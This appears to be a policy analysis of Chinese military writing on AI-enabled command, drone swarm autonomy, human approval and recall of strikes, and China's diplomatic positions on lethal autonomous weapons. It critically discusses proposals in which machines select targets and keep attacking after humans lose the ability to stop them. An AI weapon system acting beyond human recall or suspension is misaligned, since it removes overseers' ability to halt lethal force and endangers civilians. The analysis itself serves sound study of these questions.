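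Other writing in PLA Daily that autumn was more cautious about what commanders can know. An article of 5 November, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (roughly, "A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command"), accepts that better sensing, computing and precision have made the battlefield more transparent. But it argues that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain and that technology has only made it harder to see. A commander who once saw a blank patch on the map may now see a radar symbol and not realise that it is a guess generated by software. This complicates the theory of rules, because officers would have to write instructions for errors they cannot easily see.

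On 3 December the same newspaper published *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (roughly, "How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms"), which credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition, and people with understanding complex situations, making value judgments and bearing final responsibility. None of these articles describes a command system in general use. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development, but a distant one.

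### Forces assembled for one task

If machines follow common rules, a commander can in principle combine machines from different units with little preparation. Wang Jun and Yan want to assemble forces on demand, and Sheng, Liang and Song propose a "capability pool" that would make this easier. Sensing, deciding and striking would become services that work across platforms, so a commander could request a function instead of a particular vehicle. The 2025 technical standard covers the matching step, in which software combines machines into subgroups with complementary abilities and regroups them after losses.

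Suppose a theater commander wants to suppress a coastal radar for three hours. Today, the staff could assign units from several services, each with its own commander. With a working pool of unmanned systems from all the services, software might pick two army scout drones, a navy jamming boat and four air force strike drones, put them under one controller, and return the surviving ones to the pool afterwards.

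The army battalion that trained with the two scouts would lose them, perhaps in the middle of its own fight. Its commander would still have to keep them ready but would no longer decide how to use them. Finkelstein calls the services "force providers" for the theater commands, and on-demand grouping would extend that role down to the battalion. Sharing drones this way would put idle ones to use, but a commander cannot plan an attack around equipment that may be taken away. Hu Jian's "blue" force kept fighting after losing its brigade command post because its smaller units could coordinate among themselves. Units that have just met may find this harder, unless their software does the coordinating.

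Two commanders will also sometimes want the same drones. Much of the power that unit commanders lose goes to whoever ranks their requests or writes the software that ranks them.

The effect on the services would come more slowly. Theater commands already direct forces from different services in wartime, so a mixed group would fit the existing principle of command. But it would need compatible data links, which Wang Jun and Yan are still asking for, and services willing to buy machines that others will use. The air force might reasonably prefer a drone that suits its own pilots to one that suits an army brigade.

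Sheng, Liang and Song expect these changes to come in stages. In the first, AI improves parts of the existing system without changing its structure. Flat organisation and groups drawn from several domains come in the second, after the technology has passed a threshold.

### The Party's place in the chain

PLA units also have Party committees, which make major decisions collectively for the commander and political officer to carry out. In an emergency, the commander may act first and answer to the committee afterwards. When a drone has to act within seconds, there is no time to convene the committee or consult the political officer.

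Advance authorisation fits this system better than one might expect, because a committee could discuss the area, target types and abort rule the day before and approve them together. This is in one way easier than trusting a lieutenant, who may improvise. But the members would have to understand how the software might apply their rules, which even its developers may not fully know.

On-demand grouping fits less well, because Party committees belong to organised units. The PLA sets up temporary committees for longer missions, such as naval escort deployments, but a group that exists for three hours could hardly have one. Sheng, Liang and Song do not mention Party committees or political officers.

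Outsiders can read the political effect in two opposite ways. Chinese writers supply the military premises for both, but usually leave out the politics.

Some Chinese writing suggests that machines could weaken central control. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), scholars at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "How AI affects the form of war, and its strategic significance") that AI encourages decentralised, changing networks at the campaign and tactical levels. They welcome this because such networks are more flexible and harder to destroy. PLA Daily (2020), by contrast, warns that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. Its warning is about human control over machines, not Party control over the army. But the Party controls the army through people, so if people lost control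 of the machines, the Party would be unlikely to keep control of the army.

The case that machines strengthen the centre draws on a PLA Daily article of 21 June by Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026), *辩证看待精确指挥* (roughly, "Taking a dialectical view of precise command"). They hold that technology can give commanders exact control over key nodes and forces, and so ensure that units carry out the commander's intent. They also warn senior officers not to get stuck in local details or suppress their subordinates' initiative, and want the degree of control to depend on the mission, the environment and the subordinates' ability.

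The title of K. Tristan Tang's April 2025 article in China Brief refers to Xi's "trust deficit" with the PLA (Hope, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Only one of the six generals who sat under Xi on the CMC formed in 2022 remains. A leader in that position might well value weapons that follow rules from Beijing without depending on a general's goodwill. This is an inference from reading the article together with Zhu and Cai, who do not suggest using machines to get round officers whom the leadership distrusts. The PLA has not announced such a policy either.

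The two readings can both be true of the same mission. Before take-off, the people who write the rules gain control, because their instructions reach every drone without passing through officers who might reinterpret them. Once jamming cuts the link, they can no longer change those instructions. In the illustrative mission, headquarters controlled the choice of targets throughout but could not stop the attack at 03:00. Brigade and battalion commanders lose influence both before take-off and after the link is cut.

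If Xi used machines to bypass the officer corps, he would also have to trust staff officers and programmers in place of field commanders. The two men left on the CMC cannot themselves write the rules for thousands of drones or rank every request for them. A faulty or sabotaged rule could do wider damage than a disloyal commander misusing one brigade, because it could affect every machine that uses it.

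## How much would the machines decide for themselves?

China's strategy textbooks barely discuss this question. Chen and Stewart found that the *Science of Military Strategy* praises unmanned warfare without addressing how much autonomy it would need. Newspaper articles and other less authoritative texts do discuss the question, but their writers disagree.

The silence may mean that the editors of the 2020 edition did not think the matter urgent, since it came out two years before Xi told the PLA to speed up unmanned intelligent forces. They may also have had no agreed position to print. Or the PLA may have rules on autonomy and keep them secret, as it does with its joint doctrine. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and so cannot conclude from the textbooks that no rules exist. Existing equipment doesn't settle the question either, because CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms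 for Future War* (2025) describes the degree of autonomy that PLA swarms have achieved as unclear.

### Four decisions in one attack

Chen and Stewart grade autonomy as low, medium or high. For the drone sent against a coastal radar, low might mean that an operator steers it, medium that a human is in the loop, and high that a human is outside the loop.

Weapons and drones are hard to rank on a single scale of autonomy because they can operate without human control in some respects but not others. An old-fashioned moored mine cannot move or distinguish a warship from a ferry, yet it explodes without human approval. An unarmed reconnaissance drone may plan its own route around a storm, but it has nothing to fire. Which of them is more autonomous depends on whether the comparison concerns navigation or the use of force.

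Attacking the radar takes four decisions. The first is the goal, such as opening a gap in the coastal defences before a landing. The second is the target, which means picking out this radar rather than the one on a passing fishing boat. The third is whether to fire now, wait or call off the attack. The fourth is the manoeuvre, which covers the route, the height and which drone goes in first. Chinese writers largely agree that people should choose the goal and that machines can handle the manoeuvre. The target and the timing together determine who gets killed, and writers disagree about how much of those two decisions to leave to machines.

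### Keeping a person who can refuse

Most published concepts let a person intervene, especially before a strike. A PLA Daily article of 18 June 2026, *着力构建智能作战生态* (roughly, "Working to build an ecosystem for intelligent operations"), gives the example of a target that will soon move or disappear. Software plans the whole attack, assigning a drone to jam, a missile unit to strike and a reconnaissance aircraft to check the result. Combat personnel only approve (核准) the plan.

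That gives people a veto over both the target and the timing. How useful the veto is depends on how many plans arrive. If an officer needed 30 seconds to study each one properly, 40 plans an hour would take 20 minutes and 120 would take the full hour. At 400 an hour, the officer would need more than three hours for every hour of fighting. The headquarters could then add officers, slow the attack or let approval become a formality. Slowing the attack would defeat the purpose of the scheme, which is to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.

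Under the June proposal, the software would also keep learning during a war. The services would combine what their target-recognition models had learned without exchanging the raw data, and the system would adjust its tactics after combat. A fighter jet could use a recognition model that the army had developed. An officer who trusts the software because it was right all last week may be approving plans from a slightly different version today, and a pilot may depend on a model that another service trained on data from different terrain.

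Reports from units describe a more modest role for machines. In July 2026 the PLA Daily reporter Zhu Baiyan (2026) visited a command post for the article *"中军帐"静下来了* ("The command tent has gone quiet"). A commander there listed the eight steps it used to take to strike a valuable target: discover, report, verify, calculate, ask for instructions, approve, issue the order, pass it on. By the end, the target had often moved. Now a data system immediately detects when a target moves. The commander still chooses the target and when to strike, and the order then goes straight to the unit that will carry it out. Most of the time was saved in steps where people passed messages to one another.

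In a simulated drill that Zhu describes, an enemy firing point suddenly moved, and the system marked the change and sent the data to the relevant desks. The commander then pressed a key, and an adjusted plan went out to the front-line troops. This episode is harder to classify because Zhu does not explain whether the commander or the software adjusted the plan. If the software did, the drill came close to the arrangement in the June article.

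PLA Daily also makes the case for human commanders to ordinary soldiers. In *AI能当好连长吗* ("Can AI be a good company commander?"), Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun (2026) describe a company in the 77th Group Army whose soldiers had joked that they would not need a company commander once AI could direct a battle. Their political instructor, surnamed Lin, set up a contest in which he and an AI system each played the commander. In the scenario, exhausted soldiers on a mountain march asked for ten minutes' rest. The AI system checked their physiological readings, found that they had not reached their limits, and ordered them on. Lin let them rest for a few minutes and told them about a famous forced march in the Korean War. He concluded that AI is a capable tool for assisting decisions but cannot replace the people who make them.

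This is political education as much as an argument about command, and only part of the argument applies to unmanned forces. A drone swarm has no tired soldiers, so a commander's sympathy for the troops is no reason to put a person in charge of one. But the company's soldiers also objected that a machine will never step forward to take responsibility in a crisis, and that is as true of a strike as of a march.

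### "Even evolving"

The text that goes furthest toward letting machines decide is an article on new-quality combat power by scholars at the Academy of Military Sciences and the Nanjing Political Academy, published in PLA Daily on 4 December 2025. Hope quotes its key phrases in Chinese. The scholars write that decision-making is shifting faster and faster from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based" (from brains to chips) and from "cell bodies" to "intelligent entities". They say it is even (乃至) evolving toward a model with "people outside the loop" (人在环外).

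The wording suggests that the authors are making a prediction. The verbs 转移 ("shift"), 让渡 ("cede") and 演进 ("evolve") all describe a process. PLA writers who want the military to do something normally write 要, 应 or 必须 ("should" or "must"), but the phrases about decision-making contain none of these words, nor any word for danger. The most revealing verb is 让渡, which Chinese lawyers use for handing over a right. It implies that people are giving something up, though the authors do not object to it.

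According to Hope, they do warn that relying too much on certain technologies could create a path dependency that the PLA would struggle to escape. That warning is about investing in the wrong equipment, and an officer could follow it while giving machines more authority every year.

In this literature, however, predictions often lead to recommendations. Xia Wenxiang and Qiu Hongze (2026) make this move in *找准智能化条件下战略管理创新着力点* (roughly, "Where to innovate in strategic management under intelligentized conditions"), which concerns the planning and budgeting of military development. They first observe that intelligent technology is transforming war, then write that "we must" (必须) go along with the tide. They then propose replacing level-by-level approval with "distributed authorisation", although people would still set strategic goals and ethical limits. A reader used to this pattern could take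 the December 2025 article as encouragement, even though it offers none.

It is also unclear which decisions they meant. 决策 ("decision-making") can refer to any decision, from starting a war to changing direction. Elsewhere in the article they want algorithms at "every stage of the kill chain", which must include the decision to strike, but an algorithm might only advise at that stage. Hope sees a similar idea in a People's Daily article of November 2025, which describes autonomous weapons rising from "execution tools" to "intelligent nodes". A node could still need human permission to act, so the People's Daily article is weaker evidence that anyone expects people to leave the loop.

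### Two kinds of caution

Five and a half years earlier, the same newspaper had printed almost the same forecast, but presented it as a danger. In *管控好智能化风险* (roughly, "Managing the risks of intelligentization well"), published on 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned about the loss of human supervision and imagined a fully automated battlefield. As soon as war broke out, AI would pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and design fast, precise strikes on them. An opponent who expected this would have very little time to react and would be more tempted to strike first. A misjudgement by a machine making strategic decisions could then be devastating.

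Xu and Yang also worried about machines with much less freedom, such as underwater vehicles and aircraft that steer themselves. These make scouting harder to distinguish from attacking, so an opponent might mistake one for a direct attack. For example, an uncrewed submarine on a survey mission could start a fight by choosing a route close to a foreign naval base, even though it had decided only its own manoeuvre.

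They saw little chance that anyone would hold back. They described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which the great powers would all be safer if they all slowed down, but none dares to fall behind. Despite its title, their article lists risks without giving a rule for managing them. A planner could agree with all of it and still keep building the weapons for fear that the other side would build them first.

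On the same page, Li Jiyong took a firmer position when writing about the infantry of the future. He argued that people's leading role (主导作用) becomes more prominent as technology advances, because people control the machines that assist them. But Li was thinking of soldiers fighting alongside their robots, where control is easiest, and did not discuss a swarm that has lost contact 100 kilometres away.

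Zhang Long is cautious in a different way. His article, *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the same People's Navy series as Zhao and Su's, and the China Maritime Studies Institute published an English version in April 2024. He rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything. He argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence. In his view, war remains bloody politics, just causes still differ from unjust ones, and officers, soldiers and the masses still determine the outcome.

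Zhang Long gives AI a large role when he lists what it can do. He expects swarms and mixed formations of people and machines to become the main way of fighting, and he writes that weapon systems with a weak centre, or none, "will completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model." His limit, that war must still serve politics, reserves the goal of a war for people but not the choice of target or the timing of an attack. A navy could fully respect that limit and still let a drone choose when to fire, as Zhao and Su proposed in the same newspaper.

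### When machines claim their own targets

On 8 December 2026 PLA Daily published an unusually detailed scheme for delegating the choice of target. The article, by Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin (2026), is titled *管窥智能化作战管理内在机理* (roughly, "A glimpse of the inner workings of intelligentized battle management"). Zhang Long is a common name, so this may not be the Zhang Long who wrote the 2024 article.

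1. A commander states a general intention. A planning engine breaks it down into a list of tasks and attaches hard limits to them, such as boundaries on movement and periods of silence.
2. The system publishes the targets as a list to every unit, together with a common scale of their value and a threshold for acceptable cost.
3. Each unit weighs its own condition, the cost of getting there and its chance of survival. The units compare results, and the best placed one "claims" (认领) the target. If the enemy destroys it, another takes over.
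4. The units check one another's plans for crossing routes, radio interference and friendly fire, and adjust their movements.
5. Within its boundaries, each unit may change how it acts. If local trouble passes a set threshold and could affect the whole mission, the system makes related units adjust too.

The third step is the bidding that Scharre described. The first and last steps give the software more authority than Sheng, Liang and Song did a month earlier. Their theory left the rules to people, but here the commander gives a rough order and the engine supplies at least some of the rules. When things go badly wrong, the system's first response is to rearrange other units instead of calling in a person.

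Zhang, Zhu and Chen also propose a way for units to keep cooperating when jamming cuts their communications. Before the war, engineers would load every unit with the same tactical knowledge, including rules of engagement, plans for cooperation and the features of targets. This knowledge would become part of each machine's reasoning framework and "parameter weights", the numbers that determine how a trained model responds. Units that lost contact would still reach similar judgements from whatever partial information each had. They would also use cameras and infrared sensors to infer what neighbouring units were doing.

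This would keep a scattered swarm acting consistently, but not necessarily correctly. If the shared model mistakes a coastguard radar for a military one, all eight drones will make the same mistake, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The shared model could also worsen Scharre's problem of the divided swarm, since two halves that rank targets identically are more likely to attack the same radar. Commanders can't read a rule of engagement in a model's weights as they can in a written order, so they can only find out what the machine has learned by testing it, preferably in conditions an enemy might create.

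Other PLA Daily articles that autumn put more emphasis on keeping command of such systems. *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (roughly, "Mastering intelligence while embracing it"), which appeared on the same day as the scheme, asks officers to recognise the potential risks of intelligentized command as well as its benefits. The verb for mastering, 驾驭, originally referred to driving a horse and carriage, which suggests a strong animal that still needs a driver. The more bluntly titled *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), published on 1 October, argues that the effect of muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons on war depended on organisation, tactics and command as well as technology.

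### Who decides what, text by text

The table places the main texts on the four decisions. Some of the placings are interpretations, because the writers rarely separate the decisions themselves.

| Text | Goal | Target | Moment | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Jiyong, 2020 | People | People | People | Machines assist, under human control |
| Xu and Yang, 2020 | Machines may take over, a grave danger | Machines may take over | Machines may take over | Machines steer themselves, which others may misread |
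| Zhao and Su, 2024 | People | Machine identifies it | Machine, with authority given beforehand | Machine |
| Zhang Long, 2024 | People, through politics | Less centred on people | Less centred on people | Less centred on people |
| PLA Daily, 4 December 2025 | Unspecified | Moving towards machines | Moving towards machines | Moving towards machines |
| PLA Daily, 18 June 2026 | People | Software proposes, people approve | People approve | Software |
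| Zhu Baiyan, July 2026 | People | System reports, commander judges | Commander | Troops, following the commander's plan |
| Sheng, Liang and Song, November 2026 | People | Machines, under human rules | Machines, or people if confidence is low | Machines |
| Zhang, Zhu and Chen, December 2026 | Commander states it, software interprets it | Machines claim it from a shared list | Machines, following preloaded rules | Machines, within boundaries |

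Later writers do not consistently give machines more autonomy. Zhao and Su gave the machine more authority in 2024 than the June 2026 article did, and Zhu's July 2026 description of a command post is closer to Li's 2020 description of infantry than to anything published that November. The degree of autonomy depends more on what each writer was describing than on when they wrote. Those who report on troops describe commanders giving orders, while those who design future systems and worry about delay or jamming tend to let the machine decide at the moment of the strike.

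### How people can lead while the machine acts alone

PLA writers often insist that people lead, but they also expect machines to act on their own. These claims are consistent if leading means setting the task. An officer who orders a company to take a hill is leading it, even without choosing where each soldier steps. Similarly, a commander who authorises a drone's attack in advance can claim to lead the drone, even if it then attacks without further orders.

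The comparison with soldiers fails when the order stops making sense. If the defenders on the hill raise a white flag, the attacking soldiers can see that there is no longer a reason for the assault. A drone following fixed rules will stop only if the person who wrote them anticipated a surrender. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, writing about computer wargames on the same newspaper page as Li's article, argued that a computer needs someone to define every dimension of a problem in advance, while people can adapt to what nobody foresaw. They wanted computers to calculate routine matters such as movement and energy use, and people to make the command decisions.

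They were describing the simulation software of 2020. Today's AI copes much better with situations nobody has spelled out for it, and it might recognise the white flag. But a machine that can work out for itself when an attack no longer serves its purpose is also interpreting that purpose, and it may stop too early or too late. Greater flexibility makes the machine safer in unforeseen situations by giving it some influence over the goal, which is the one decision almost every writer reserves for people.

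Setting the task is also a very low standard of control. Even the moored mine meets it, because a sailor decided where to lay the mine. An assurance that people lead therefore rules out little except a machine that sets its own task. Two more useful tests are whether a person looks at the target before the strike and whether a person can still stop the attack once it has begun. Under the June 2026 proposal, somebody at least sees the plan. With Zhao and Su's drone, nobody in the rear needs to see the target, and jamming could block a recall.

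## What has the Chinese government said about human control of weapons?

Chinese diplomats have promised more human control than many PLA writers want. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), a text for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It also states that countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend such weapons at any time, and that humans must bear final responsibility. This would keep a person on the loop, able to suspend a weapon, but the paper does not ask for a person in the loop who approves each strike.

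The wording has varied since then, and the differences matter for a swarm that has lost contact. The 2021 version requires only efforts, so an army that tried and failed to build a jam-proof recall link would still comply. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is stricter because it describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, with no exception for failed efforts.

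Two Chinese texts from 2025 do not mention suspension. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which China submitted to the UN in April, repeats only the points about human control and final responsibility. So does the passage on military AI in the November 2025 white paper on arms control, which the ministry carries in English. In that passage, the stated purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". A drone that fires under a commander's advance authorisation is not taking an unauthorised action, even if nobody can call it back. China may have omitted suspension only for brevity, since both texts cite the 2021 paper approvingly.

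### The five marks of an unacceptable weapon

In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into acceptable ones, which states would regulate, and unacceptable ones, which they would ban. It gave these marks of an unacceptable weapon:

1. Lethality: "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
2. Autonomy: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
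3. Impossibility for termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: by interacting with its environment, the device learns and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

China's proposed ban covers weapons with "all of the five characteristics". China also wrote that the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five, so others could be added. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, adding one would make the ban narrower.

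China had presented the same five marks in April 2018 as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's record of the talks. A weapon that lacked any one of the marks fell outside that definition. The 2022 version treats such a weapon as something to regulate, although China would let each country choose its own measures.

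Also in April 2018, China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that China did not want the ban to cover development or production (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*). The same day China announced its position, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). A country can develop a weapon and offer not to use it without contradicting itself, but other countries would have to trust the offer.

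The 2022 paper no longer limits the ban to use. However, it suggests following the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids using or transferring such lasers but not developing or making them. A ban modeled on that protocol could still be consistent with China's 2018 position.

### Testing a swarm against the marks

The eight drones in the earlier radar-hunting example choose their own targets from a preset list, and their authorisation expires at 04:00. Headquarters can recall them until jamming cuts the link at 02:40.

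| Mark | While headquarters can recall the swarm | After the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present: the explosives can kill a radar's crew | Present |
| Autonomy | Absent: headquarters can intervene | Arguable: nobody can intervene now, but somebody could before 02:40 |
| Impossibility for termination | Absent: the recall works | Arguable: no person can stop the attack, but the 04:00 limit will |
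| Indiscriminate killing | Absent: the drones attack only listed radars | Absent |
| Evolution | Absent: the software does not change in flight | Absent |
| Total | One of five | One to three of five |

The proposed ban would not cover the swarm in either case. Even if the drones also learned unpredictably in flight, they would have at most four marks, because they would still select targets. The fourth mark leaves nearly every weapon a military would want outside the ban, and a drone becomes less likely to fall under the ban as it gets better at choosing targets.

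The swarm can meet China's description of an acceptable weapon while its link works, provided it also complies with the laws of war. Once the link is cut, nobody can suspend it "at any time", so it no longer qualifies. It does not meet China's description of an unacceptable weapon either, and China proposed no third category.

The standard for acceptable weapons is therefore surprisingly strict. Read literally, it would rule out the drone that Zhao and Su want if that drone were still authorised to strike after losing contact. The PLA could meet the standard by making every drone stop when contact fails, but then an enemy could end the attack by jamming. China might reasonably defend advance authorisation by saying that the 04:00 limit is itself a form of human control, but a limit set before take-off does not let anyone suspend the attack at 03:00.

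### Does the definition ban anything?

Critics say that China has offered to give up only weapons that no military would want. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, wrote in Lawfare in 2018 that the five-part characterisation was very narrow, with many exclusions. An unstoppable weapon that kills regardless of target would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and China accepted that rule by treaty in 1983. The proposed ban would therefore mostly cover weapons that no army could lawfully use as designed.

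The UN talks have been using a much broader definition. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The eight drones would meet this definition with or without their link.

The comparison is slightly unfair to China's 2022 paper, because the draft's definition covers every weapon the rules would apply to, only some of which would be banned, while China's five marks identify the weapons to ban. The criticism applies fully to the 2018 version, which used the same marks to define all the weapons under discussion.

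China gave several reasons for its approach in 2022. It argued that much of the technology also has civilian uses, and that broader talks would bring more disagreement and make any result less likely. It pointed out that the UN weapons convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons. In China's view, autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if the drone plays no part in killing, and autonomy in some steps of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. China also argued that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to peaceful technology.

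It also wanted negotiators to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles, for example, poses less danger to civilians than a drone that searches a town for people.

The reconnaissance argument is correct, but it does not justify five marks, because a ban on lethal weapons that choose their own targets would already permit unarmed drones. The argument about reaching agreement is better, since a narrow ban is easier to accept. A narrow ban could also be a first step, and China did invite more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But a first step that requires no military to change anything does little for human control.

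### Nuclear weapons and the military AI summits

When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without legal force, and it does not mention software that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response. It also does not apply to conventional drones. The white paper's passage on military AI, published a year later, does not repeat the statement.

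In 2025 a UN committee adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted against it, but China was not.

China has been less willing to sign the non-binding statements issued at the military AI summits that governments hold outside the UN. It endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

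One possible reason China did not endorse the later texts is that, as its white paper says, it objects to rules made by "certain country blocs" and wants the UN to take the central role. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the 2023 text, which came from the same series of summits. The later texts are also more detailed, which may have put China off.

### From Geneva to Zhuhai

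The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing these weapons and asked for substantive progress as soon as possible. Since any party can block a decision there, China risks little by supporting the forum, whether or not it wants a treaty.

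The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, can decide by majority. It approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with China abstaining. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports a second vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a 2025 vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Such resolutions show how much support new rules have, but they are not binding.

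An expert group under the CCW completed three years of work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a consensus report, after weeks of dispute over its contents. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged countries not to weaken the draft's definition or its prohibitions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final report as heavily watered down.

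At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the text was weakened during the last night. Supporters first accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

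The conference adopted that weaker mandate on 21 November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China. Because the conference decides by consensus, China must have chosen not to block the final text. This does not show whether it would have accepted binding negotiations. China can still insist on its five marks when drafting begins.

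Two weeks later, on 6 December, the PLA air force addressed foreign officers at a seminar on unmanned intelligent technologies in Zhuhai, attended by representatives from more than 30 countries. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026), an air force official called for better communication on policy and coordination on rules. Xinhua reports no statement about human control. The seminar was partly a sales event, since it included a showcase of unmanned products and took place the day before China's main arms and aviation show opened in the same city.

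### What binds the PLA

China's papers on human control are statements of policy. Beijing can change the positions it took in them and in the Xi–Biden statement without breaking any treaty. The Geneva decision binds countries to a process but contains no rule about weapons. As a party to the CCW and its five protocols, China is bound by them, but none specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

The general laws of war prohibit a Chinese commander from deliberately attacking civilians or launching an indiscriminate attack with any weapon, including a swarm. But they do not expressly require a person to approve each strike or to be able to recall the weapon.

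The Pentagon has a public internal rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it updated in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Still, outsiders can ask officials about the directive's text and review procedure.

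China has published no equivalent for the PLA. In its April 2025 submission it urged all countries to establish and improve their own laws and regulations on military AI, and in the white paper it stressed the need for a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. It did not name, in either text, a PLA regulation that does these things. The PLA may have a secret one, but that could not reassure foreign governments.

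China is bound by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. The article requires members to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but they do not have to publish the result.

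## What has the PLA fielded so far, and what holds it back?

The PLA has flown armed and reconnaissance drones for years, but it has shown much less of the intelligent forces its writers want. Chen and Stewart found in April 2025 that the PLA had used swarms in exercises, that teaming between drones and crewed aircraft was rudimentary, and that no prototype was publicly known to be fully operational. The last finding can only apply to newer, more autonomous designs, because the GJ-2, an armed drone with a pilot on the ground, was already in service years earlier. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the GJ-2 was in active service when it appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in 2018.

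Public evidence about the newer equipment varies in strength. A drone shown in a parade may be only a mock-up. If troops have used it in an exercise, someone has learned to operate it. If the PLA has assigned it to a named unit, it probably has crews, mechanics and a commander who plans around it. Most of the evidence since April 2025 comes from displays and exercises.

### The parade of September 2025

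On 3 September 2025 the PLA held its first grand parade in Beijing since 2019, and three of the formations consisted entirely of unmanned equipment. The land formation included reconnaissance and attack vehicles, mine clearers and four-legged "robot wolves". The maritime formation had large underwater vehicles, uncrewed boats and a minelaying system. The air formation had the GJ-11 stealth attack drone, several drones designed to accompany crewed fighters, and a shipborne helicopter. Lorries carried the aircraft and boats past the stands, so the parade did not show how well they worked.

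Chinese officials said before the parade that all the weapons in it were in active service. If that was true of the drones built to accompany fighters, the PLA had fielded several aircraft that no outsider had seen with a unit. The officials also had a reason to use the term loosely, because a rival who believes a drone is in service may spend money on defending against it even if it is not. In *PLA's Unmanned Warfare Trajectory from 2019 to 2025 Military Parade*, Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, calls the parade the "highest form of global strategic signalling" to the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and others.

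### The air force

The air force's best-known new formation is a GJ-11 drone flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, a jet that jams radars. It appeared in *梦远* (roughly, "A distant dream"), a short film marking the air force's anniversary in November 2025. Long, Yin and Sun write that the three aircraft could carry out the first "door-kicking" attack of a campaign and clear the way for those behind them. The GJ-11 looks suitable for the job. In *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, a US Army article from December 2025, Wood and Kite put its combat radius at 1,200 kilometres and its top speed at over 1,000 kilometres an hour, fast enough to keep up with a cruising fighter.

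The film is better evidence than a parade because it shows the three aircraft flying together. But it does not show who was controlling the drone, and keeping formation is much easier than finding and attacking a target together. Wood and Kite still use the future tense when they write that the GJ-11 "will serve" as the J-20's wingman, carrying extra weapons and sensors. Commercial satellite photographs showed three GJ-11s at Shigatse, an operational air base in Tibet, in August and September 2025. The aircraft has therefore probably left the test centre, but the photographs do not prove that a combat unit flies it routinely.

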